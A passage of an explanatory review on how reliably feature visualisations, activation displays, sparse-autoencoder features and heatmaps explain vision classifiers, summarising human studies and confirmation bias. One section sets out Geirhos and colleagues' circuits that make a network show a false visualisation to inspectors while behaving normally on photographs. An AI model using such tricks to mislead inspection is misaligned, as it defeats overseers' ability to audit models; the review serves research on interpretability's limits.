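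The IoU threshold of 0.04 is low. If the mask and the concept cover equal areas, a score of 0.04 means that only 8% of the mask lies on the concept. One of the project's example units for "dog" scores 0.216, or about 36% under the same assumption. The mask's fixed size also limits the scores of common concepts. A concept that fills 10% of the collection cannot score above 0.05, even if the whole mask lies on it. A score just above the threshold may therefore come from a unit that mostly activates outside the concept, or from one that precisely detects a common concept.

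The method cannot find a concept that Broden lacks, and it keeps only the best label for a unit that matches several concepts. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) notes that only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit. Its more serious objection is that overlap does not show whether the network uses the unit. Bau and colleagues studied the causal role of units in a 2020 follow-up.

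### The normal range

These displays mainly show a unit's strongest responses. Suppose a channel's activation reaches 10 for close-ups of dog faces, but only 2 or 3 for carpets and lawns. Its top nine photographs, and probably its synthetic image, would show dog faces. But if carpets and lawns are much more common than close-ups of dogs, most of the channel's total activation comes from carpets and lawns, and later layers receive those weaker activations too.

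Synthetic images can even drive responses outside the normal range. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) applied the method to a model that predicts brain activity, so some of the results could be checked against neuroscience. For a brain region that responds to faces, the synthetic images drove the predicted response about four times as high as a real photograph of a face did. Across a series of visual areas, however, the images grew in scale and complexity in the order that neuroscientists expect. The images can therefore contain information about what a unit is selective for, even when they are a poor guide to what usually activates it.

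The simplest remedy is to show images from more of the activation range. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) divides the range from zero to a feature's highest activation into ten equal intervals and samples photographs at random from each.

### Units with several meanings

Some neurons respond to a mixture of things, such as cats and cars. One explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a pattern across several neurons. If "cat" activates neurons 1 and 2, and "car" activates neurons 1 and 3, then neuron 1 responds to both, but neurons 2 and 3 still distinguish them.

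A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network used to recover such patterns. It is trained to rebuild a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions, chosen from a list much longer than the number of neurons. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one thing and can then serve as the unit in a display. Klindt, O’Neill and colleagues (2026), in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, treat extracting features and testing whether they match human concepts as separate steps.

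Researchers still have to find out what each direction responds to, and they do so with the same displays. *SALVE*, for example, synthesises images for its directions with the penalties described above. It is also not settled that single neurons are the wrong unit. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that neurons in language models gave as sparse a description as autoencoder features. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert warn that random combinations of neurons often look meaningful too, though less often than single neurons. A coherent panel of pictures is therefore weak evidence that the network uses that direction.

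### Networks built to show a false picture

Geirhos and colleagues asked whether someone could change a unit's visualisation without changing what the unit does on photographs. Their first method is a small circuit added to the classifier Inception-V1. Let F be the unit for "feather" and D a unit that responds to doughnuts. A new unit E looks at the input and outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. Three more units combine them, where k is a number larger than any activation of D or F:

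B = ReLU(D − kE)

C = ReLU(F + kE − k)

A = B + C

E is 1 for a photograph, which makes B zero and A equal to F. E is 0 for a synthetic image, which makes C zero and A equal to D. The visualisation search starts from noise, which E already classifies as synthetic, and every later step follows the gradient of D. Unit A therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualisation shows a doughnut.

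Unit E is a small network trained on about 1.28 million photographs and 472,500 images from various stages of the search. It correctly distinguished the two kinds in 99.49% of new images. Geirhos and colleagues used a copy of the circuit for every label to give each label another label's picture. They also made a unit show the *Mona Lisa* by storing the painting in a filter's weights. The classifier's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

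The second method needs no detector, because synthetic images usually activate units far more strongly than photographs do. Geirhos and colleagues added a second term to each of the 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50, with a threshold so high that no photograph reached it. The search that generates the synthetic images does reach it, and the added term then dominates the picture. All 512 visualisations became nearly identical, and accuracy did not change.

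Geirhos and colleagues concede that an inspector who knew about one of these tricks could look for it, but a developer could then try another. They also point to later work by Bareeva and colleagues, who manipulated visualisations by training the model further. Like a heatmap, an activation display is weak evidence about a model whose developer had a reason to hide something.

### Different paths in an ordinary network

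Most developers have no such motive, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unmanipulated Inception-V1. If a synthetic "cat" shows which features the network uses to recognize cats, it should activate much the same units across the layers as a photograph of a cat does. They chose ten labels at random and made ten synthetic images for each. At every layer, they computed the rank correlation between the activations for a synthetic image and those for photographs with the same label. They rescaled these correlations so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs with the same label and 0 is the similarity between photographs with different labels.

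Similarity stayed close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. In many of the layers before that rise, a synthetic image of a cat was no more similar to a photograph of a cat than a photograph of a pizza was. Differences limited to low-level features would be harmless, but the gap extended to layers that earlier work describes as responding to parts of objects.

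Unfamiliarity alone does not seem to explain the gap. Geirhos and colleagues repeated the comparison with new baselines, including photographs of objects that match none of the network's labels. In all but the last few layers, two such photographs of the same kind of object still resembled each other more than synthetic images resembled ordinary photographs.

Some of the gap may also reflect differences in layout. The correlation compares whole grids, up to 802,816 values in one layer, so it depends on where things are in the image as well as what they are. Photographs with the same label often share a layout, with the object in the middle, while synthetic images tend to repeat a motif across the frame.

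Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. The evidence supports this fairly well for the class scores of this network, visualised with this method. However, they did not run the check on hidden units, where people use these pictures most, and other networks may differ. Pictures from a network that has not been manipulated are still not arbitrary, because the search did find a pattern that raises the unit's response. But the evidence does not support the further claim that the same pattern is what makes the unit respond to photographs. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend using the pictures to explore a network and form hypotheses, but not to confirm those hypotheses.

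Top-activating photographs pass this check automatically, because they are photographs. Someone can still manipulate which ones come out on top.

### How little a maximum reveals

In the theoretical part of the paper, a perfect visualisation shows a user the images that excite a unit most and least, along with the unit's response to each. The question is whether the user can then predict the unit's response to any other image.

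Two simple units on two pixels, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), show the difficulty:

f = 0.9x₁ + 0.1(1 − x₂)

g = 0.1x₁ + 0.9(1 − x₂)

Both f and g reach their maximum of 1 when the first pixel is white and the second black, and their minimum of 0 when the colours are swapped, so their visualisations are identical. But when both pixels are white, f is 0.9 and g is 0.1.

Without any visualisation, a user who knows a unit's lowest and highest responses can guess the midpoint and never be wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that the visualisation's two images guarantee nothing better, whatever rule the user applies. For every unit, there is another with exactly the same visualisation, and the user's prediction for that other unit is off by at least half the range on some image. This holds for neural networks in general, for functions made of straight pieces,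 and even for functions that only rise or only fall. The user cannot reliably tell even whether a response is nearer the maximum or the minimum. The images guarantee a better prediction only for very simple functions, such as a straight line in one variable or a constant. If the user also knows that the response changes slowly enough from image to image, they can answer the weaker question of which end a response is nearer.

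The theorem covers only maximisation without a penalty. A penalty on contrast would separate f from g by making the pixel with the larger weight stand out more. But a penalised search still returns a single image, which other pairs of units would share. Geirhos and colleagues expect their result to extend to panels of top photographs, since two functions can have the same five or ten highest points and differ everywhere else.

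This is a worst-case result, like the theorem about heatmaps from Bilodeau and colleagues. It shows that the pictures can't be guaranteed reliable for an unknown network, but not how often they mislead in trained ones. People predict some units' responses from the pictures better than chance, which is consistent with the theorem. Geirhos and colleagues also tested whether simpler units are easier to interpret. Across 84 units, people predicted responses better when the gradient changed direction less at the start of the search (a rank correlation of −0.36). A second measure of simplicity, taken over the whole search, showed no relation, and they call the evidence preliminary.

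### Displays that stay closer to real images

Newer methods are designed to keep synthetic images near the photographs a network normally receives. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) matches the activations of reference photographs instead of maximising the response. These photographs either have the right label or strongly affect the unit. The method records their activations in several layers, then adjusts the synthetic image until each channel shows a similar spread of values. For each channel, it sorts the values from the photographs and from the synthetic image, and reduces the differences between values of equal rank. Sorting discards position, so a dog can appear anywhere in the image. But an image tiled with dog faces would have too many high values, so the method discourages it.

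The table shows how often ResNet-50 and CLIP, a separate network that relates images to text, each gave the synthetic images their intended label.

| Images | ResNet-50 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| Real photographs | – | 69.1% |

The first two rows are striking because those methods were designed to raise the score of that same label. According to Görgün and colleagues, the images also contain irrelevant features that lead the network to other labels.

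VITAL's images are much easier to recognise, partly because the method copies statistics from real photographs of the labelled class. Realistic pictures can still mislead, as Geirhos and colleagues had already described. If every cow in the training data stands on grass and a unit responds only to grass, a realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass their check. For hidden units, Görgün and colleagues weight each activation by its relevance to the unit, which should remove features that merely appear alongside the one the unit responds to. However, the weights come from an attribution method, so any error in that method affects the picture.

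Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, criticise displays that select images with an activation cutoff. If the number of images halves with each extra point of activation, half of those above any cutoff lie within one point of it, so a small change in the cutoff changes much of the selection. They prefer to weight every natural image in proportion to exp(β × a(x)), where a(x) is the image's activation and β controls how much more strong activations count. Of all distributions with the same average activation, this one is closest to the natural distribution of images, as measured by KL divergence. In a test on artificial data, when the average activation was 7, a small shift in the target changed the selection about half as much with this weighting as with a cutoff.

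They produce pictures by sampling from this weighted distribution with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, and apply the method to autoencoder-style features of the vision model DINOv3. The old doubt about generators also applies here. Görgün and colleagues consider diffusion models promising, but say that researchers must first find ways to stop them adding their own artefacts.

Each example in *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) includes an image that activates a feature strongly, a map of where the feature fires, an image that activates it weakly, and two reconstructions, one made with the feature turned down and one with it turned up. The reconstructions show what changes when the feature alone changes, which no collection of photographs can show. The paper's prompts require a one-sentence description that fits all this evidence. The description is then used to judge which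 of two new images activates the feature more.

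## Can people tell from activation displays what a unit responds to?

Researchers can measure how much people learn about a unit from a display by showing them the display and asking them to predict the unit's response to images that aren't in it. This is a kind of *forward simulation*, in which a person predicts what a model will do on new inputs. Here they predict one unit's activation rather than the classifier's label.

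### Picking the more exciting image

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested people on 45 channels of GoogLeNet. Participants saw nine images that activated a channel strongly and nine that activated it least. With these on screen, they had to pick which of two new photographs, one from each end of the channel's activation range, activated it more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

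Ten people familiar with such networks took part. They were right 82% of the time when the images at the sides were synthetic, made with the method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert. When the images were photographs, they were right 92% of the time, and their correct answers came 3.7 seconds faster on average. With nothing at the sides, they did little better than guessing. The advantage of photographs surprised Borowski and colleagues, who had included them only as a simple baseline.

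The photographs had an advantage because the test images were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people use these displays to understand how networks respond to natural images. That is a fair reply if the claim is that a channel detects dog faces in photographs.

In a second experiment, with 23 people, experts did no better than people with no knowledge of the field. Accuracy was still higher with photographs than with synthetic images in every layout. With one strongly exciting image, it was 73% for a photograph and 64% for a synthetic image. With the full set of 18, it was 91% for photographs and 72% for synthetic images. That 72% is ten points lower than in the first experiment, which used the same layout but a different selection of channels.

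These figures come from a deliberately easy test. The weakly exciting photograph was always among the 20, out of 50,000, that excited the channel least, and the other ranked near the top. On the paper's project page (2020), Borowski and colleagues explain that participants are judging which middle image is more similar to those on the right. People can do that without any idea of what the channel detects. The researchers were often surprised that participants had chosen the correct image, and could not explain how they had done it.

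### Covering part of an image

Synthetic images are supposed to be better than photographs at isolating the cause of a unit's response from the rest of the scene. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They made two copies of a photograph that strongly excited a unit and covered a square of 90 by 90 pixels in each. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to say which copy still excited the unit more.

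Five groups of 50 crowd workers took the test. Those who saw no display were right 60% of the time. The other four groups saw synthetic images, photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch. All four scored 66% or 67%. The two lead authors also took the test and beat the crowd workers by only 1 to 6 percentage points.

Without a display, people scored 60% by guessing from the photograph alone. A rule that always picks the copy with the main object uncovered would score 63%, as would one that picks the copy whose hidden pixels vary least, on the assumption that a patch of blue sky rarely matters. With the displays, people scored about seven points higher than without them, and about four points higher than these rules would.

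The test may understate what people learned. When a fixed-size square covers both a dog's eyes and its snout, someone who knows that a unit responds to eyes has no advantage over someone who thinks it responds to snouts. Still, synthetic images did no better than photographs at what was meant to be their strength.

### Larger networks and less extreme images

Networks built since GoogLeNet (2014) might be easier to understand. A larger network has room for a separate unit for each thing it represents, which should reduce superposition. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the task with two middle images on 767 units from nine networks. The networks had 6.8 million to 89 million weights and were trained on about one million to 400 million images. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers, of which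 76,000 passed the quality checks.

When people were shown photographs, their accuracy was around 80% for every network. It was slightly lower for the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the Vision Transformer, than for GoogLeNet. People were more accurate with photographs than with synthetic images on every network for which the researchers made both.

The tests so far used the images in ImageNet that excited each unit most and least. Zimmermann and colleagues then repeated the test on two networks with slightly less extreme images, from the 99th percentile of each unit's activations, which still excite the unit more than 99 out of 100 photographs do. Accuracy fell sharply, and with synthetic images it was close to guessing. With photographs, it fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. The units that people predicted well in the easy test were not reliably the ones they predicted well in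 the harder tests, so the easy test could not be used to identify well-understood units.

What people learned from the images that activate a unit most strongly did not carry over well to more ordinary images. One possible reason is that strong and moderate activations have different causes, in which case the display would show the wrong images for the harder test. Zimmermann and colleagues think this is unlikely because the activations tail off smoothly, with no separate cluster at the top. But activations that tail off smoothly can still have different causes, such as dog faces at the top and carpets lower down.

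### Right answers by elimination

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found a flaw in the task. Suppose the images that excite a unit least all show corn, and so does one of the two test images. A participant can then pick the other test image without knowing what excites the unit. Some participants in Borowski and colleagues' experiments had already reported doing this.

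To measure the effect, Colin and colleagues kept the images that excite the unit least but replaced those that excite it most with photographs from the middle of the unit's ranking, around number 25,000 of 50,000. These mid-ranked photographs give little or no information about what excites the unit, so anyone relying on them should score 50%. People scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 (62 participants, 2,480 trials) and 53.6% on the transformer ViT-B/32 (46 participants, 1,840 trials).

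Elimination therefore raises the scores, and it raises ResNet-50's more than ViT-B/32's. In the 2023 comparison, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. When Colin and colleagues subtracted each network's own baseline, the order reversed: ResNet-50 was 23 points above its baseline and ViT-B/32 was 27 points above.

The reversal holds only if subtraction is the right correction. Another option is to divide each network's gain over its baseline by the distance from that baseline to 100%. This gives 23 points out of 40 for ResNet-50 and about 27 out of 46 for ViT-B/32, or roughly 58% for both. It is safer to conclude that a three-point difference in raw accuracy cannot rank two networks. This also weakens the finding that scale brings no improvement, because each of the nine networks may have a different baseline and Colin and colleagues measured only two.

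This flaw is less likely to affect the other results. The experiment with covered squares used only images that strongly excite the unit, and it included a comparison group that saw no display. The advantage of photographs over synthetic images also appeared when Borowski and colleagues left out the least exciting images.

### Clicking and describing

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two images with tasks that participants could not answer by elimination. Participants saw a synthetic image for a unit, the nine photographs that activated it most, and RISE heatmaps showing where it fired in each photograph. In one task, they clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the unit to fire. In the other, they described in a sentence what the unit responded to and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

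The units were directions that sparse autoencoders found in the last layer of six vision transformers. Two of the models, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, were trained on labelled images. The other four, each about the size of ViT-B, are *foundation models*, which developers train on very large datasets for use in many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained on images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP on images paired with text.

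The researchers used the same 559 photographs for each model so that the units tested would be comparable. For each photograph, they chose the three directions that contributed most to the model's label. They recruited about 440 people, of whom 377 passed the checks, and analysed about 13,400 answers.

They scored each click against a RISE heatmap of the new photograph. Let *p* be the share of pixels with a lower value than the clicked one, and *m* the share with a value below the heatmap's average. The score is

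0.5 × p/m if p is less than m

0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m)/(1 − m) otherwise

A click on a pixel of average value scores 0.5, and a click on the strongest pixel scores 1. If a unit fires in one small spot, so that 80% of the pixels are below average, a click on a pixel stronger than 90% of the others scores 0.75. If the activity is spread more evenly and only half the pixels are below average, a click on a pixel of the same rank scores 0.9.

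Random clicks do not always average 0.5, which Colin and colleagues call the chance level. They average 0.75 − 0.5m, where m is the share of pixels below average. This is 0.5 when half the pixels are below average and 0.35 for the unit with one small spot. Models whose units fire in small spots therefore have a lower chance level, and their scores may understate how well people did.

Descriptions received two scores. For *plausibility*, a version of CLIP measured how well the text matched the parts of the nine photographs where the unit fired most. Descriptions paired with the wrong unit averaged 0.19 on this score. For *agreement*, a language model measured how similar different people's descriptions of the same unit were. The table shows the median click score, multiplied by 100, alongside the other results.

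| Model | Clicks | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (labels) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B (labels) | 86 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B did better than all four foundation models on clicks, plausibility and agreement. People were most confident about DINOv2, although it came last on clicks and agreement and second to last on plausibility. The differences in confidence are small, but how well people think they understand a display is evidently a poor guide to how well they actually do.

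The size of ViT-B's lead on clicks depends on the heatmap method used for scoring. When Colin and colleagues rescored the same clicks with another method, HSIC, ViT-B scored 74, DINOv3 and CLIP both 72, DINOv2 65 and SigLIP 58. ViT-B's lead over DINOv2 and SigLIP is therefore fairly secure, but most of its lead over DINOv3 and CLIP disappeared. ViT-S dropped from second place to fourth. The choice of images may also have favoured the models trained on labels, because the researchers used ImageNet both as the source of the photographs and to decide which directions mattered.

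The models whose units fired in more compact regions did better on all three measures, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.99. Colin and colleagues also report that interpretability is unrelated to how well a model performs on tasks such as classification, but the evidence for this is weak because it comes from only six models. One correlation they count as non-significant, between plausibility and performance at dividing an image into labelled regions, was −0.77. With so few models, a correlation of that size could be due to chance or reflect a real relationship.

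### How well people understand autoencoder features

The click scores show that people can learn something about where an autoencoder's directions fire, but it is less certain that these directions are the network's own parts. Colin and colleagues trained a second autoencoder for each model from a different random start and looked for matching directions. For DINOv2, 84% of the original directions had a close match, but for CLIP and DINOv3 only about half did. Leaving out the unmatched directions changed the click scores by at most about three points, so people can learn where a direction fires even if it doesn't reappear in a second autoencoder.

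Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues asked people for more detailed predictions in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (September 2026). The study used photographs of birds and two autoencoder features of DINOv2, one for branches and one for water. Participants saw five photographs, each divided into 16 squares with the feature's activation marked as low, medium or high. They wrote down what they thought the feature responded to, then marked the squares of ten new photographs with the levels they predicted.

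Most people named branches and water correctly, but they found it much harder to mark where the features fired. The correlation between their marks and the true activations averaged 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water. The feature did not fire at all in six of the 20 test photographs, and only seven of the 16 participants recognised this in all or nearly all of them.

This is a small study of two features, both chosen from among the most active. Chiaburu and colleagues also excluded participants whose descriptions were missing or very vague, which probably raised the scores.

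The study's main purpose was to check an automatic substitute for human participants. A language model reads captions of the squares along with their activations, writes an explanation, and uses it to predict the activations of new squares. Its predictions for the two features correlated with the actual activations at 0.66 and 0.88, better than people's did. The model also tended to do better on the photographs where people did better (a correlation of 0.62), but with only 14 photographs the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87.

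Chiaburu and colleagues then applied the automatic test to 27 combinations of autoencoder, network and image collection. The average score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, even though every autoencoder reproduced the network's activations well. The scores did not correlate with another common measure, the similarity among the images that activate a feature.

The two measures lead to different conclusions about whether autoencoders help. In DINOv2's final layer, the language model predicted autoencoder features better than the network's own units (0.35 against 0.28), but the images that activated the network's own units were slightly more alike. A high score on one such measure therefore doesn't prove that people would understand the features.

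### What a unit does for the label

Even perfect predictions in these experiments would leave a separate question open. Suppose a unit responds to snow with activation *a*, and the classifier computes its "husky" score as

S = w × a + contributions from other units

If a photograph of a snowy field gives an activation of 3, the unit adds 6 to the score when *w* is 2, adds nothing when *w* is 0, and subtracts 6 when *w* is −2. The activation display is the same in all three cases. A participant who correctly worked out that the unit responds to snow would pick the right photograph and click on the right place every time, without learning whether snow makes the classifier more or less likely to answer "husky".

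The experiment with covered squares concerned cause and effect, but only the image's effect on the unit. Colin and colleagues selected directions that mattered for the label, but they identified them with gradient times input and did not ask participants to judge the directions' importance.

Borowski and colleagues cite 2018 work by Morcos and colleagues suggesting that easily understood units are less important to a network. If that holds generally, someone who browses a dashboard and stops at the clearest pictures will tend to learn about units whose removal would have little effect on the classifier.

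## Why people accept a heatmap that looks right

Someone who expects a husky classifier to rely on the dog will usually accept a heatmap that highlights the dog. Accepting it is reasonable only if the heatmap would have looked different for a classifier that relied on the snow in the background. Confirmation bias makes people less likely to check this.

### How much a plausible map is worth

Bayes' rule tells us how far a plausible map should change someone's mind. Call a classifier sound if it relies on the animal and not on the background, and suppose a user thinks it is as likely to be sound as unsound. Suppose also that a heatmap method produces a plausible map for 90% of sound classifiers and 80% of unsound ones. After one plausible map, the probability that the classifier is sound is

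(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.53

In this example, the heatmap raises the probability that the network relies on the object from 50% to 53%. The percentages are invented, but in practice a heatmap could well have a high chance of highlighting the object even when the network doesn't rely on it. Some methods trace edges regardless of what the network has learned, and in many photo collections the object is so large and central that even a random pixel often lands on it.

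An implausible map is stronger evidence than a plausible one. It appears for 10% of sound classifiers and 20% of unsound ones, so seeing one lowers the probability that the classifier is sound from 50% to 33%.

Ten plausible maps are stronger evidence than one if each is independent of the others. Each map then multiplies the odds that the method is sound by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, so ten in a row raise the probability from 50% to 76%. But if the method highlights dogs because they have sharp edges, it will do so in all ten photographs, and the later maps will add almost no evidence to the first.

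### Where the bias comes in

The choice of images can make a heatmap more persuasive than it should be. Suppose a developer makes three heatmaps and presents the most convincing one. If the maps are independent, at least one will look plausible for 99.9% of sound classifiers and 99.2% of unsound ones. An audience that gave the classifier a 50% chance of being sound should raise that only to 50.2%. A developer can choose misleading images without intending to deceive anyone. Someone checking a husky classifier naturally chooses clear photographs of huskies, although photographs of empty snow and of huskies on grass would be better tests.

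Many maps are ambiguous. A red patch that covers a dog's legs and the snow around them could come from a classifier that uses the legs or one that uses the snow, and viewers can read it as whichever they expected. Folke and colleagues found that people tend to assume an AI system makes decisions the way they do. Someone with that assumption will take a red patch on a dog's head to mean that the classifier recognises the dog by its face, as a person would.

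People also stop looking once they have an explanation that fits. Balayn and colleagues (2022) observed developers stopping after the first apparent bug. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a similar effect in an eye-tracking study of radiologists. When an AI system wrongly gave no warning of a cancer, the radiologists looked at the images less, and the median share of cancers they found fell from 71% to 39%. The system gave prompts, not heatmaps, but a heatmap that leaves a region unhighlighted could similarly discourage people from looking there.

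Finally, a user can blame the heatmap method, rather than the classifier, for any map that looks wrong. Suppose eight of ten independent maps look plausible and two don't, as we would expect from the unsound classifier in the example. Counting all ten lowers the probability that the classifier is sound from 50% to 39%. If the user dismisses the two bad maps as glitches and counts only the other eight, their estimate rises to 72%.

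### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) measured how readily people accept predictions that come with an explanation. They ran 19 studies with 50 online participants each, testing Grad-CAM and three classifiers designed to be easier to interpret. BagNet scores small regions of an image separately and adds up the scores, so its heatmap shows the evidence it used. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree compare parts of an image with patches of training photographs, and their explanations show the matches.

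In the *agreement task*, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that the prediction was right. The researchers withheld the label names and mostly used bird species, so that participants would have to rely on the explanation and not on what they already knew. The last column of the table applies Bayes' rule to the results to give the probability that an accepted prediction is right, assuming half of all predictions are right.

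| Explanation and images | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Probability that an accepted prediction is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% | 52% |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% | 57% |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2% | 53.6% | 58% |
| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0% | 62.8% | 51% |
| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% | 56% |
| BagNet, ImageNet | 66.0% | 64.4% | 51% |

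Participants accepted more than half of the wrong predictions in every study. For bird images explained with Grad-CAM, a participant being convinced by a prediction was about as informative as the plausible map in the invented example.

Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, but the experiment does not establish the cause. It had no group that judged predictions without an explanation, because without labels such a group would have had no basis for judging them. Participants may simply have assumed that a classifier is usually right, which is a sensible assumption about most classifiers. The results do show that the explanations did little to correct any such assumption.

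The *distinction task* makes it harder to accept an explanation just because it looks reasonable. Participants saw explanations for four different labels side by side and had to pick the correct label, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. With Grad-CAM on birds, they chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the classifier was right, but only 26.4% of the time when it was wrong, which is no better than guessing. On ImageNet photographs, the two figures were 51.2% and 30.0%. The maps therefore helped people least when the classifier was wrong, which is when they most needed help.

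The maps did contain information about the classifier. When it had misidentified a bird, participants could pick out the label it had chosen 53.6% of the time, but they could not tell that the label was wrong.

In the agreement task, participants' confidence barely correlated with how well the Grad-CAM maps matched the object's position. This complicates the idea that people accept a heatmap because it covers the right object. However, participants did not have the label, which viewers usually use to judge where the map should be.

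Participants still valued the explanations. Kim and colleagues asked them how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be before they preferred it to one with explanations. On average, participants wanted 6.2% higher accuracy for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9% higher for high-risk uses such as self-driving cars. They also rated their own understanding of the explanations at 3.8 out of 5 after the task, and lowered this to 3.5 when they learned how they had done. Several said they had expected to do better, and none said they had expected to do worse.

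### A heatmap made without the classifier

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) compared people who saw heatmaps with people who did not. The 320 participants saw a photograph, the label that the classifier ResNet-34 had given it and the classifier's confidence, and decided whether the label was right. One group saw nothing else. Three groups also saw a heatmap, and a fifth also saw the three most similar training photographs with the same label (the *nearest neighbours*).

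Two of the heatmaps came from the attribution methods Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbation, the second of which searches for the small part of the image that gives the label the highest score. The third came from a separate network that highlights the most prominent object in any photograph. This network did not use ResNet-34, so its maps could not contain information about how ResNet-34 reached its answer. The table gives each group's average accuracy on ImageNet photographs of all kinds and on photographs of dogs, where participants had to judge the breed.

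| Shown with the label | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Confidence and Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Confidence and Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Confidence and object highlighter | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Confidence and nearest neighbours | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Neither Grad-CAM nor the object highlighter helped people in either task. On ImageNet the three kinds of heatmap did not differ significantly. On dogs, people who saw Extremal Perturbation maps or nearest neighbours did significantly worse than those who saw only the confidence. People who saw Grad-CAM maps also did worse, but not significantly.

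These scores are worse than they look, because about two thirds of the labels were wrong and a person who rejected every label would have scored around 67%. A third of the photographs had the right label, a third had a wrong one, and a third were *adversarial images*, which the researchers had altered slightly to make the classifier get them wrong. All five groups scored below 67% on dogs, so they must have accepted many wrong labels. On the adversarial dog photographs, heatmaps and nearest neighbours both tended to make people agree with the classifier's mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the heatmaps often marked a large part of the dog's body and no particular feature. Such a map would look equally right for a Gordon setter and a Bernese mountain dog.

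Heatmaps look more useful if we consider only unaltered photographs and weight the results by how often each kind occurs in practice. On ImageNet, a program that accepted every label above a certain confidence was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw only the confidence reached 84.8%, and people who also saw a heatmap did better still, reaching up to 88.8%. Some of this gain may have come from accepting more labels, which explanations tended to encourage and which helps when most labels are right. But people who saw the object highlighter's maps also improved, even though they rejected more labels than the other groups, so this can't be the whole explanation. Their improvement can't have come from learning how the classifier worked, but a map that outlines the main object may help people look at the photograph.

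On unaltered dog photographs, the confidence-based program scored 81.1%, higher than people did with any of the heatmaps. People with nearest neighbours scored slightly higher than the program, at 82.9%.

Knowing about the methods did not obviously help. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the test with 11 machine-learning researchers. The five who used Grad-CAM averaged 68.0%, and the six who used nearest neighbours averaged 76.7%. Because the groups were very small and neither saw confidence alone, this is at most a hint that experts are not immune.

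How a heatmap looks also affects which methods get tested. Nguyen and colleagues dropped plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and SHAP after a pilot study because the maps were too noisy to be useful to participants. This was reasonable for a study of usefulness, but a noisy map can accurately show a noisy gradient. If developers choose methods by appearance, they will favour smooth maps even when noisier ones are more accurate.

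### How the display changes the verdict

Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, studied how viewers decide whether a map matches an object. They asked people whether Grad-CAM maps covered most of an object, stayed mostly within it and included its most characteristic parts. They displayed the maps as continuous heatmaps, contour lines or masks that show only the pixels above a threshold, and varied the range of values on display.

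The type of display significantly affected people's answers, so two viewers can disagree about the same map because one saw it as contours and the other as a mask. People were also more likely to approve of maps whose values were nearly all very high or very low. Clipping and similar processing can change the share of in-between values without changing the classifier.

People also objected less to maps that were too large for the object than to maps that were too small. A map that covers a husky and some snow may be a sign that the classifier uses the snow, whereas a map that covers only the husky's ears may come from a classifier that recognises huskies by their ears. Viewers checking for spurious cues could therefore miss the first classifier's reliance on the background and distrust the second, which has no such fault.

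Zhao and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels a photograph "grass" while its map covers a beagle reasonably well. Because the map does match the dog, a viewer would wrongly expect the label to be "beagle".

### What happens when doctors use them

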